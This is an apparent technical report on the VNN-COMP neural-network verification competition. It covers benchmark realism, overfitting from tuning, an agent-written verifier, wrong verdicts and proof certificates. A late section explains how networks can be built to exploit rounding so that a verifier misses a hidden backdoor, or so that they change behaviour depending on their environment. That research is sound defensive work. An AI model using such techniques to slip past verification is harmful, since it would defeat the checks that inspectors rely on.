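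Using one verifier to measure difficulty biases the sample against that verifier. Eighteen of the instances were included because α,β-CROWN had failed on them, so a rival with different strengths could have done better, but none did. Vibecheck came second with 33. The method also needs a lot of computing time. The timeouts alone add up to 832 hours, whereas ReluSplitter produces an instance in under five seconds. The measurements will go out of date as verifiers improve, so the sample will need replacing if it is to stay hard.

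### How well the benchmarks represent real uses

Harder instances are not necessarily more realistic ones. Many of the benchmarks start from a real application, and their proposers then simplify it until verifiers can handle it:

| Benchmark | Original system | What the verifiers receive |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO | an object detector, YOLOv2 | a version with a much smaller network at its core |
| NN4Sys (database index) | a tree of networks, in which one chooses the next | a single larger network |
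| LSNC | a controller and the quadrotor it flies | the controller and a small ReLU network that imitates the quadrotor |
| ViT | an image-classifying transformer | a shallower, narrower one with a simpler form of normalisation |

Benchmark proposers have practical reasons for departing from the original systems. *NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) describes growing interest in neural networks for databases, operating systems and networked systems, many of them safety-critical. But most verifiers can't read a network that chooses another network, so an exact copy of such a system would have tested little besides whether verifiers could load the file. The power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, also had to build the physical constraints into the network itself because the old property format had no trigonometric functions.

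These changes limit what a proof establishes. A proof on LSNC shows that the controller is stable when it flies the imitation quadrotor, but extending that result to the real aircraft would require a bound on the difference between the two. On YOLO, the property holds if at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the object, even if all the others are wrong.

Benchmarks with realistic networks can also test very modest properties. MetaRoom tests whether an indoor robot's vision system still recognises an object when the camera moves, but only for tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a robot's camera would constantly exceed those limits.

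The benchmarks from Collins Aerospace, a supplier of aircraft systems, come closer to industrial practice. One of them, Collins RUL CNN, contains three networks that estimate from sensor readings how much longer an aircraft component will last. Collins wants such networks to pass certification, and the benchmark's properties reflect what an engineer might ask. Some require the estimate to stay stable when between two and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction when a reading shifts, or to stay within an expected range under given conditions. Seven verifiers solved all 62 instances in 2026, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. Current verifiers can evidently check the properties a manufacturer cares about in networks of this size, which have at most 262,000 parameters and 800 inputs.

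The company's other benchmark, in the extended track, uses a much larger network, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. Each of the six instances has a one-hour time limit. Four verifiers solved all six, but every property was false, so the results don't show whether any verifier could prove a true property of a network with that many inputs.

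## Tuning verifiers to known benchmarks, by hand and by AI agent

Most of the networks in VNN-COMP are public well before the final run, so teams have time to adapt their verifiers to them. Some of that work makes a verifier more useful to everyone, but some may help only on the competition's own instances, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

### Support, tuning and overfitting

Supporting a benchmark means enabling a verifier to read and analyse the benchmark's networks and properties at all. In 2026, for example, nnenum's developers added some support for residual connections, which carry a value past one or more layers unchanged. This helps anyone who wants to verify a network with such connections.

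Tuning means choosing a verifier's settings or strategy for a particular benchmark. Agate's developer, David Shriver, did very little of it. He reduced the batch size (how much the GPU processes at once) on benchmarks with large networks, as an ordinary user with a large network probably would.

Overfitting occurs when gains on the competition's instances don't carry over to comparable new ones. Measuring it takes four results, because both the default and the tuned settings have to run on both known and new instances. If $G$ is the share of instances solved with tuned settings minus the share solved with default settings, then

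$$\text{overfitting} = G_{\text{known}} - G_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose tuning raises the share of instances a verifier solves from 60% to 70% on known instances, but only from 60% to 63% on new ones. Then seven of the ten percentage points gained on the known instances are overfitting. If the share rises to 70% on both, there is no overfitting, however specialised the settings are.

The result depends on which new instances count as comparable. New images for the same network are closest to the known benchmark, followed by a newly trained network of the same design, then a network for a different task. Tuned settings can work on new images but still fail on a new network.

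### What new random seeds prevent

Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition runs each verifier with parameters its developers supply. Several teams say they use different settings for different benchmarks. A ban on this tuning would be hard to enforce because the networks are public, and a program could recognise a benchmark from something as simple as the number of inputs.

The main safeguard is that teams fix their settings before they see the newly drawn instances, so a verifier can't simply store the answers.

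This protection has gaps. On ACAS Xu, a program could in principle store the 47 counterexamples and 139 "unsat" verdicts and return them at once, although there is no sign that any entrant has. Other benchmarks also have little or no variation. The program that selects networks for TLL Verify Bench is deterministic, and ml4acopf has a fixed seed. In Collins RUL CNN, a seed generates the robustness and monotonicity properties, but the proposers supply the "if-then" properties ready-made.

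Even a new draw comes from a limited pool. The ViT benchmark, for example, uses only the CIFAR-10 test images that pass its filter. If $M$ images pass for a network, two independent draws of 100 share $100^2/M$ images on average. With a pool of 2,000, they would share five. A team could run its verifier on that whole pool in 56 hours at 100 seconds per image.

New seeds also remove gains that come from luck. Suppose that a team tries $k$ settings on $n$ instances and keeps the best, although in the long run all of them would solve the same share $p$. The winner's result will on average be too high by about

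$$m_k \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of any two settings, and $m_k$ is the expected largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.87 for 20 draws, 3.24 for 1,000). With 20 settings, 200 instances and a true share of 75%, the excess would be 5.7 percentage points if the results were independent. In practice, different settings mostly solve the same instances. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the excess to 1.8 points. On a benchmark with new instances this bonus disappears in the final run, but on ACAS Xu the team keeps it.

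A long search for better settings can also make true performance worse while test results keep improving. Researchers who tune machine-learning models call this "overtuning". In the programme of COSEAL (2026), a workshop on configuring and selecting algorithms, Schröder, Baratchi and colleagues report that it occurs across a wide range of tuning studies. Their early results suggest that overtuning is worst with little data, and that remedies for it can reduce performance where it is weak. That work did not cover verifiers, but several VNN-COMP benchmarks are also small.

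A new seed can't prevent tuning to features that every draw shares. For example, ViT's filter removes images on which an attack succeeds, so a team could skip the attack there and spend the whole 100 seconds on the proof. If this let the verifier prove two more images in every hundred, the gain would last within the competition, because every new draw passes through the same filter. On unfiltered images, an attack might succeed on 30 in every hundred, so skipping it could lose up to 30 verdicts to gain two.

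### What teams change between benchmarks

The developers' own descriptions in the 2025 and 2026 reports show which choices vary:

| Verifier | What varies | How the developers choose |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | the first method of analysis | by the size and complexity of the network and its input |
| PyRAT | what to split | inputs on small problems, neurons on larger ReLU networks |
| α,β-CROWN | use of an integer programming solver | on smaller networks |
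| Agate | batch size | smaller on benchmarks with large networks |
| SobolBox | search method | a separate mode for inputs that must be 0 or 1 |

NNV's developers are the most explicit, writing that they "tailor the solver approach depending on the benchmark at hand". On every benchmark, NNV first samples a fixed number of inputs in search of a counterexample. If it finds none, it usually works up from coarse approximations to the exact method, but on some benchmarks it starts further along this sequence. Starting with the exact method saves time on a small network but could use up the whole time limit on a large one. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers also mention choosing different modes and representations for different benchmarks.

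Many of these choices follow a rule that a user could apply to a new network, such as splitting the inputs when there are few of them, so they have a good chance of working there too. A setting that works well on one benchmark for no known reason gives a user much less guidance.

Tailoring can also make a verifier more reliable, as it did for SobolBox, which estimates outputs from sampled points. The networks in SAT ReLU encode logical formulas, so only inputs of 0 and 1 count. For such benchmarks SobolBox has a separate search mode that never answers "unsat", because its developer recognises that a random search over these inputs can't prove that answer. SobolBox gave 33 wrong verdicts on SAT ReLU alone in 2025, but only two on the whole regular track in 2026, both on cGAN.

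The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate version of its program for each competition. The team's entry in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) described that version as "only for reproducing competition results" and directed everyone else to the latest version. The 2025 and 2026 entries do much the same. The program behind the winning score therefore isn't the one the team recommends for ordinary use. This is weak evidence of heavy tuning, because keeping a frozen copy is also good scientific practice.

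NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, write that their verifier "does not require parameter tuning", unlike many modern verifiers, and runs on the VNN-COMP benchmarks without any. That makes its results more relevant to an ordinary user, but it doesn't rule out overfitting. Developers who test on the same benchmarks every year will tend to keep default settings that do well on them, so even one set of defaults can overfit the collection as a whole.

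### What a new benchmark reveals

Challenging Certified Training was new in 2026, so no team had past results on it. The older CIFAR-100 benchmark also tests the robustness of image classifiers, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how verifiers cope with something less familiar. These are the 2026 scores, with the best verifier at 100, and the number of counterexamples found:

| Verifier | Score, CIFAR-100 | Score, new benchmark | Counterexamples, CIFAR-100 | Counterexamples, new benchmark |
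|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 33 | 11 |
| Vibecheck | 98.8 | 86.8 | 33 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 85.6 | 52.6 | 33 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 74.4 | 42.1 | 31 | 10 |
| NNV | 65.6 | 7.9 | 12 | 3 |
| SuperSimple | 20.6 | 28.9 | 33 | 11 |
| n2v | 20.0 | 10.5 | 32 | 4 |

Every verifier ranked below α,β-CROWN except SuperSimple did worse on the new benchmark, relative to the winner. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but so could the new benchmark's difficulty, because many of its instances are hard by design and hard instances widen the gaps between verifiers.

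The counterexamples are more informative. SuperSimple found 11 of them using only a standard attack, so these instances were evidently not too hard. NeuralSAT found as many counterexamples as any other verifier on CIFAR-100 but only 4 on the new benchmark, and n2v found 32 on CIFAR-100 but also only 4 on the new one. If NeuralSAT had found all 11, its score would have been 71.1 instead of 52.6. Its attack may work less well on networks trained to be provably robust, or it may stop too early. Either way, settings that were adequate on a familiar benchmark were poor on a similar new one. This is only a warning sign, since it rests on 11 counterexamples from one benchmark.

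The same benchmark allows a rough comparison between α,β-CROWN's standard and competition settings. Kaulen sampled the 60 instances from a test in which α,β-CROWN, using its standard configuration, solved 24 of them within 100 seconds and another 18 within 1,000. The competition allowed 360 seconds on average, so the standard configuration should have solved between 24 and 42, assuming similar hardware. α,β-CROWN solved 38 in the competition, so its competition settings may have helped it solve as many as 14 more instances, or none.

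### What automated configuration has measured

Choosing settings by hand is slow, and computer scientists have long tried to automate it. A configuration tool takes a program, the possible values of its parameters and a set of instances, then searches for the values that give the best average performance on those instances.

König, van Rijn and Hoos applied this idea in 2022 to MIPVerify and Venus, two verifiers that turn each instance into a mixed integer program and pass it to a general-purpose solver. They first looked for a single better solver configuration, but found none that significantly improved the average running time. A configuration could be 500 times as fast as the default on one instance and time out on another that the default could solve. They therefore built portfolios, which are sets of configurations with complementary strengths. These reduced processor time by average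 factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus.

A small example shows how a portfolio can win when no single configuration does. Imagine two instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

| Configuration | Instance A | Instance B | Average processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 500 s | 100 s | 300 s |
| Alternative | 1 s | 1,000 s (timeout) | 500.5 s |
| Both at once, stopping when either finishes | 2 s | 200 s | 101 s |

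The last row includes the time used by both processors. The alternative performs poorly on average, but running it alongside the default cuts total processor time by two thirds.

These gains show that settings can matter as much as a new algorithm. They also suggest that tuning by hand, which usually means choosing one configuration for each benchmark, may miss much of the benefit, because the best choice can vary between instances of the same kind. The figures may not apply to today's leading verifiers, because the defaults of a general-purpose solver were never meant for neural networks and so left more room for improvement. In 2026 Kaulen and Hoos applied automated configuration to α,β-CROWN, which has many settings unrelated to any integer programming solver. Ladner and colleagues cite that work when discussing how complex the best verifiers are to configure.

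Unequal tuning can also make one method look better than another. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, measured this effect in the related field of certified training, which produces networks that are easier to prove robust but usually have lower ordinary accuracy. Each method has settings that control this trade-off. Researchers had usually tuned a new method by hand until one configuration compared well with earlier results, and most publications did not disclose the tuning procedure.

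Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos gave every method the same budget and used an automated search to vary all the relevant settings together, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the weight on provable robustness. The search looked for a Pareto front, the set of configurations for which neither kind of accuracy can improve without a loss in the other. Running a complete verifier on every candidate would have taken too much compute, so they guided the search with an incomplete verifier that needed less.

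Most methods had configurations that beat their published results on both measures, because earlier researchers had tuned them too little. Once every method was tuned equally, recent progress looked smaller than the original papers had suggested, particularly for larger changes to the input. No method was best throughout. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

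VNN-COMP avoids part of this problem because each team tunes its own verifier instead of relying on a rival to do it well. But the α,β-CROWN team listed nine people in 2026, while Agate, SobolBox and SuperSimple had one each, so the ranking reflects how much work a team could put into the benchmarks as well as the quality of its methods. AI agents may change this because they let a very small team do much more of that work.

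### Vibecheck, a verifier written with an AI agent

Vibecheck finished second in 2026, its first year, with 2278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2344.0. Its developers, Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University, describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

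Bak and Wehbe call Vibecheck's GPU-based branch-and-bound solver "maybe new", while Vibecheck's other components are established techniques. Vibecheck gave 3,108 correct verdicts in the regular track, of which 1,947 were proofs and 1,161 were counterexamples. It starts in 1.7 seconds, compared with 5.6 for α,β-CROWN.

The same laboratory's older verifier, nnenum, finished eleventh and solved 1,378 instances, fewer than half as many as Vibecheck. Part of the gap is because nnenum uses no GPU and supports fewer types of network. Still, in two months the agent and its two supervisors produced a much stronger competition entry than nnenum, which the laboratory had been developing for years.

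Vibecheck has no entries in the competition's table of incorrect results, while α,β-CROWN has one, nnenum has 58 and NeuralSAT has 94. Having none is impressive for a new program of this complexity, but it only means that nobody exposed an error.

Bak is one of the competition's organisers, wrote nnenum, and proposed or co-proposed three of the 2026 benchmarks. He knew which techniques to ask for and how to recognise a suspicious result. Vibecheck therefore shows what an expert can do with an agent, but it is weak evidence of how well a newcomer would do.

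The competition also gives an AI agent unusually good material to learn from. The benchmarks and earlier entrants' verdicts and running times are public, and the leading verifier is open source. Teams receive their results from the competition's online platform, and since 2026 they can also run the organisers' evaluation software on their own machines. An agent could repeatedly change the code, run a benchmark, compare the verdicts with those of earlier verifiers, and keep the change if the verifier solves more instances. This process would improve the verifier but also fit it to the benchmarks.

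In their description for the competition report, Bak and Wehbe do not specify what feedback Claude had or whether they tested Vibecheck on benchmarks that had played no part in its development. If the two months ended when teams had to submit, development began around May, while others were still proposing benchmarks for 2026. The results themselves offer some indirect evidence:

| Benchmarks | Vibecheck solved | α,β-CROWN solved | Vibecheck as a share of α,β-CROWN |
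|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve in the regular track since 2024 | 2,283 | 2,294 | 99.5% |
| The other twelve regular benchmarks | 825 | 870 | 94.8% |
| Challenging Certified Training alone | 33 | 38 | 86.8% |

Of these three groups of benchmarks, Vibecheck came closest to the winner on the one with the longest record of published answers and was furthest behind on the new benchmark. This fits the idea that its development relied on past results. But Vibecheck trailed by 45 instances on the other twelve benchmarks, and 14 of those came from Traffic Signs Recognition, which dates from 2023, so age can't be the whole explanation.

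However, an agent that had only learned to reproduce old verdicts could not have done as well as Vibecheck did on the extended track. Vibecheck scored 574.0 out of 600, while PyRAT, in third place, scored 478.0. Four of the six benchmarks were new in 2026 and used only the new property format. Vibecheck must have averaged at least 93.5 on those four, even if it had a perfect score on the two older ones. The new benchmarks were still public before the final run, though, so Vibecheck's developers could have adapted it to them as well.

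### SAT solvers that agents have improved

In 2025 a group at Nvidia tried something similar with SAT solvers. In their system, SATLUTION, language-model agents repeatedly rewrite a solver's full source code, test it for errors and speed, and keep the versions that do better. The agents started from solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition and used that year's instances for development. The group reported that the resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition on the 2025 instances, and beat both the 2024 and 2025 winners on the 2024 instances.

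Only the result on the 2025 instances is good evidence of general improvement, because the agents had worked with the 2024 instances throughout and success there could reflect overfitting. Even this evidence is limited, because some families of problems return from year to year and the 2025 instances were already public by the time anyone could compare the new solvers with that year's winners.

The developers of Vibecheck could do the same. They have published the exact version that competed in 2026, so anyone could run it unchanged on benchmarks that first appear in 2027. If its results on those stayed close to those of α,β-CROWN's 2026 version, overfitting would probably not explain Vibecheck's second place.

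### An experiment that would measure overfitting

VNN-COMP's published results don't directly measure overfitting, because they don't compare default with tuned settings on both known and unfamiliar networks. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their aims for future editions. It would help to know first how much tuning contributes to the scores.

A suitable experiment would start with a family of networks that already appears in the competition, such as the CIFAR-100 classifiers. The organisers would train further networks of the same design and keep them secret. Each team would submit two versions of its verifier, one with default settings for everything and one with whatever settings it likes. The organisers would then run both versions on three sets of instances:

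- the instances that the teams used during development;
- new images for the same public networks;
- images for the secret networks.

If the gain from tuning disappears on the second set, the settings were overfitted to particular images. If the gain remains on the second set but disappears on the secret networks, the settings were overfitted to particular networks, which a new seed can't reveal. All three sets would need the same filter, or differences in difficulty would distort the comparison.

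The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that the two versions give different results on a share $d$ of the instances. With $n$ instances in each set, the standard error of the difference between the gains on two sets is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}}$$

If $d$ is 10%, detecting a loss of three percentage points at two standard errors takes about 890 instances per set. Running both versions of each verifier on two such sets, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance, would take at most 99 hours. That is less than the 147.5 hours the organisers already had to allow for each verifier in 2026, but it would cover only one family of networks.

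An easier first attempt would use the two networks that the proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark dropped after 2022. Developers of newer verifiers have had little reason to tune for those networks, so comparing results on them with results on the two current networks could show whether newer verifiers do unusually well on the networks that are still scored.

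## Wrong verdicts, rounding errors and checkable proofs

VNN-COMP's organisers can check a "sat" verdict by running the network on the counterexample, but they accept an "unsat" verdict unless another verifier refutes it. A wrong "unsat" therefore earns points if no other verifier finds a counterexample.

The published counts of wrong verdicts combine two kinds of error. One is a false proof, an "unsat" verdict on a property that fails. The other is a "sat" verdict with a missing or invalid counterexample, which is much less dangerous because a simple check exposes it. The totals only sometimes show which kind occurred. On ACAS Xu in 2026, for example, ACT had three wrong verdicts but found valid counterexamples to 46 of the 47 false properties, so at most one of the three was a false proof.

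### Credit for verdicts that prove nothing

SobolBox estimates a network's output range without proving that the estimate is correct. It spreads sample points evenly over the allowed inputs, uses a standard optimiser to push the most extreme outputs further, and treats the result as the full range. That range can be too narrow, whereas bound propagation errs by making it too wide. For example, the two-neuron network from the earlier bound propagation example has a true maximum of 2. If its search reached only 1.9, SobolBox would wrongly answer "unsat" when checking whether the output never exceeds 1.95. CROWN's upper limit of 3 would lead to "unknown".

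SobolBox's developer says that its verdicts that a property holds are unsound. Kaulen and colleagues still credit it with 1,122 of them under the strict count for 2025, more than any other entrant except α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and with a score of 593.3 out of 1600. Its 317 counterexamples alone would have earned about 230 points, even without penalties, so more than half of its score came from verdicts that don't prove the property holds.

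Many of those verdicts were nevertheless right. They came from seven benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN settled every instance, so its results can serve as an answer key:

| Benchmark | Network inputs | SobolBox's credited "unsat" verdicts | α,β-CROWN's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 30 | 795 | 433 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 118 | 139 |
| NN4Sys | 1 to 308 | 107 | 194 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 59 | 59 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 400 to 800 | 19 | 39 |
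| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| cGAN | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Sampling works well when a network has five inputs or fewer. With 30 inputs, halving each range once gives about a billion boxes, and any practical sample leaves nearly all of them empty. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN received credit for 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples, covering all 1,080 instances. SobolBox returned 795 "unsat" verdicts, 362 more than α,β-CROWN's proofs, so under the strict count the two tools received credit for contradictory answers on at least 362 instances.

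NNV's record on CIFAR-100 in 2025 is just as suspicious. It answered "unsat" on 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved only 100 and found counterexamples on 29. The totals imply that NNV answered "unsat" on all 171 instances without a known counterexample and on 19 of the 29 with one. The cause could be a bug or NNV's method for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

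These errors were found because the benchmark's proposers had deliberately kept some false properties. On YOLO, where nobody found a counterexample, NNV answered "unsat" on 71 of 72 instances that year and came first, ahead of α,β-CROWN with 61. In 2026 NNV had no results on YOLO, and its count on CIFAR-100 fell to 93. Nobody has refuted ACT's 200 "unsat" verdicts on ViT in 2026 either. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the same instances, which supports most of those verdicts, but it did not settle the other 77.

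### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark can expose false proofs more reliably if its proposer knows the answers in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, one of the organisers, built SAT ReLU this way. He generated 50 random formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, with 2 to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable. He then encoded each formula as a network with one hidden layer, using one neuron per clause and two per variable. Outputs of the following form match his description:

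$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_{\text{clauses}} \text{ReLU}(1 - p - q - r)$$

$$y_2 = \sum_i \left(\tfrac12 - \text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x_i) - \text{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac12)\right)$$

Here $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the values of the three terms in a clause, and every input lies between 0 and 1. A counterexample must make $y_1$ at least 1, which requires every clause to be true, and $y_2$ at most 0, which requires every input to be exactly 0 or 1. So a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

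In 2025 SobolBox was the only verifier with wrong verdicts on SAT ReLU. In 2026 Agate had 42, SuperSimple 14 and CORA one. CORA proved all 50 properties that hold, so its wrong verdict must have been on a formula with a solution. The benchmark is a good test of case splitting, but its networks are small and fully connected, so it would not expose a bug in the code for convolutional or attention layers.

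*SoundnessBench* (2024) instead plants counterexamples in trained networks. Verifiers usually attack a network before trying to prove anything, and if the attack succeeds, the proof code never runs. A useful test therefore needs counterexamples that standard attacks miss. To produce them, the researchers trained each network to give wrong answers at a few chosen points and correct, robust answers on most other inputs. They planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, and can keep the locations secret from verifier developers.

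VNN-COMP 2025 used a simpler version with 50 instances, all of them false. Three verifiers had results on it:

| Verifier | Counterexamples | False "unsat" verdicts | Score, strict count | Score, tolerant count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 84.0 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 36.0 | 0 |

NeuralSAT and CORA finished second and fourth that year, and neither guesses its verdicts. Their 30 false proofs suggest that bugs or numerical errors affect serious verifiers too, and that ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal them. Under the strict count, both verifiers gained points for "unsat" verdicts on a benchmark where every such verdict is wrong by design, because the scoring program relied on rivals' counterexamples and did not use the known answers. Kaulen and colleagues planned to explore using the known answers as the reference, and Ladner and colleagues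 still listed this as a plan a year later.

The 2025 version had another weakness. Every property in it was false, so a team that knew this could hide its verifier's bug without fixing it by stopping the verifier from answering "unsat" on this benchmark. The 2026 version has 60 instances and a second network. At least some of its properties appear to be true, since five verifiers each received credit for 14 proofs. SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples only with a standard attack, found none, so the counterexamples are evidently hidden from that attack. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39.

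CORA had no wrong verdicts on this version, NeuralSAT had eight, and α,β-CROWN had one. That was α,β-CROWN's only wrong verdict in the 2026 regular track, and its own team had proposed the benchmark. The totals don't show whether these nine errors were false proofs or invalid counterexamples.

### How rounding can change a verdict

In some disagreements, no tool is clearly wrong, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4, and the property requires the sum to stay below 100.5.

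| Order of addition | First step | Result | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100.4, rounded to 100 | 100 | holds |
| 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) | 0.8 | 100.8, rounded to 101 | fails |
| exact arithmetic | | 100.8 | fails |

Most neural networks run on 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so the rounding errors are much smaller. But a network adds thousands of numbers, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders. This explains the disagreements between machines that Wu reported in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues write that they had not noticed this problem in earlier competitions.

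The problem arises mainly for counterexamples close to the boundary between satisfying and breaking a property. Attacks tend to produce these because they can stop as soon as the property fails. They also tend to push inputs to the ends of their allowed ranges, where a rounding error in the last digit can put an input just outside the range.

Rounding can also cause a false proof if a computed upper limit comes out slightly below the true one. The standard remedy is to round every upper limit up and every lower limit down. On the three-digit computer, rounding up at each step of the first calculation gives 101 and then 102, a loose but safe upper limit on 100.8. Doing this throughout a network slows the computation and loosens the limits.

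PyRAT's developers are the only team in the 2026 report to say that their verifier accounts for rounding. In 2025 they said without qualification that PyRAT was sound for floating-point arithmetic. In 2026, when they moved to a GPU machine, they limited the claim to calculations on a CPU. PyRAT may therefore lose this guarantee when it uses the GPU to run faster.

### Tolerances and contradictory verdicts

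Of the two counts for 2025, the strict one accepts a counterexample as valid only if it breaks the property in the organisers' own run, while the tolerant one also accepts a miss of up to a millionth. The tolerance turned 433 "unsat" verdicts from right to wrong:

| Verifier | Wrong verdicts, strict | Wrong verdicts, tolerant | Where the new ones arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
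| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |

The ranking hardly changed. NNV fell from 796.4 points to 697.3 and dropped from fifth to sixth, behind nnenum, while SobolBox stayed last.

The name "strict" is misleading, because the stricter check on counterexamples made this count more lenient towards false proofs. The number of credited counterexamples stayed the same for every verifier, so a counterexample that narrowly failed the check must still have earned its 10 points, even though it could no longer refute another verifier's "unsat".

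The tolerant count has the opposite fault, because it can penalise a correct proof. Suppose a property requires an output to stay below 1, and the output's true maximum is 0.9999995. The property holds, so a verifier that proves it is right. But an input that reaches the maximum is within half a millionth of a violation, so the tolerant count treats it as a counterexample and marks the proof wrong. PyRAT's two verdicts on MetaRoom could be cases of this kind, but the 30 on SoundnessBench could not, because that benchmark's proposers planted the counterexamples.

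For 2026 the organisers adopted a compromise. They run each counterexample with fixed software versions on the CPU of the machine type that the team chose, and then apply these rules:

| Input meets the property's conditions | Output | Points for "sat" | Can refute an "unsat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly | breaks the property | 10 | yes |
| exactly | misses by at most 0.0001 | 10 | no |
| exactly | misses by more | −150 | no |
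| not exactly | any | −150 | no |

This protects a correct proof from a counterexample that works only because of a tolerance, and avoids penalising a verifier for small differences between its arithmetic and the organisers'. But two contradictory verdicts can still both earn full points, which appears to have happened in Adaptive Cruise Control, a new extended-track benchmark with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs there, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, both a proof and a counterexample were credited on at least one instance.

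The output tolerance is also a hundred times larger than in 2025. A verifier can now earn points for a "sat" verdict on a true property if its attack comes within 0.0001 of a violation. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers' own run also rounds, so it can't determine whether a borderline counterexample is valid in exact arithmetic. Keeping the software the same makes the official answer reproducible, but another computer may still give a different one.

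### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Rounding errors rarely matter when a property holds by a comfortable margin. Someone who wants to deceive a verifier, however, can design a network that makes them matter. Consider a network that contains this calculation, with $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$y = (x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216$$

In exact arithmetic $y$ equals $x$, but in 32-bit arithmetic the first sum always rounds back to 16,777,216, so $y$ is always 0. A verifier that works in 32 bits without allowing for rounding could report that this part of the network has no effect. On a computer that uses 64 bits, or subtracts the large numbers first, the signal passes through and could trigger harmful behaviour.

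Zombori and colleagues used rounding in this general way in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) to hide a backdoor from a supposedly complete verifier. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that an attacker doesn't always have to build the network. They searched an ordinary trained network for inputs that a complete verifier wrongly declared robust. They did construct a network to make an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

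A verifier that rounds safely can still be wrong about how a network behaves in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the output a network would have in exact arithmetic from its output on the machine that runs it. In the three-digit example, a verifier could correctly prove that the exact sum is below 100.9, yet one order of addition returns 101. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of their environment, such as the order and precision of calculations, and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

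These attacks matter most when the person who supplies the network has a reason to cheat, for example to pass a safety inspection. They do not show that rounding often causes false proofs for networks that developers train in good faith. SoundnessBench is better evidence on that point, although its networks are also unusual by design.

### What a proof certificate contains

A verifier is such a large program that proving its code correct would be close to impossible. It is more practical to have the verifier produce a proof for each "unsat" verdict, which a much simpler program can check. Isac and colleagues did this in 2022 for Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, using a result from linear algebra called the Farkas lemma.

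The two-neuron network shows how it works. The property to prove is that $y$ is at most 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the certificate has to rule out every $y$ of 2.5 or more. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the outputs of the two neurons. If both are active, the network consists of three equations:

$$x_1 + x_2 - h_1 = 0$$

$$x_1 - x_2 - h_2 = 0$$

$$h_1 + h_2 - y = 0$$

Adding the equations gives $2x_1 - y = 0$. But $x_1$ is at most 1 and $y$ is at least 2.5, so the left-hand side is at most −0.5 and can't equal 0. No counterexample exists in this case. The certificate is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1), which the checker applies to the equations before adding them.

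In general, the equations have the form $A\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{0}$, and each variable has a lower and an upper limit. A certificate is a list of multipliers $\mathbf{w}$ for which

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top} A\,\mathbf{x} < 0$$

for every $\mathbf{x}$ within the limits. This contradicts the equations, because they make the left-hand side zero. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the equations and limits have no common solution. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

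The full certificate also records how the verifier split the problem. The proof given earlier for this network had three cases:

| Case | What the combined equations give | Largest possible left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | $h_2 - y = 0$ | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both active | $2x_1 - y = 0$ | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| First active, second inactive | $x_1 + x_2 - y = 0$ | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

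The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each case ends in a contradiction. It doesn't matter how the verifier chose its splits or found the multipliers.

Rounding errors in the multipliers also do little harm. If the verifier writes 1.0001 instead of 1 for the third equation in the case where both neurons are active, the sum is at most −0.49985, which still proves the case. If an error were large enough to remove the contradiction, the checker would reject the certificate rather than accept a false proof.

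### Checking the checker

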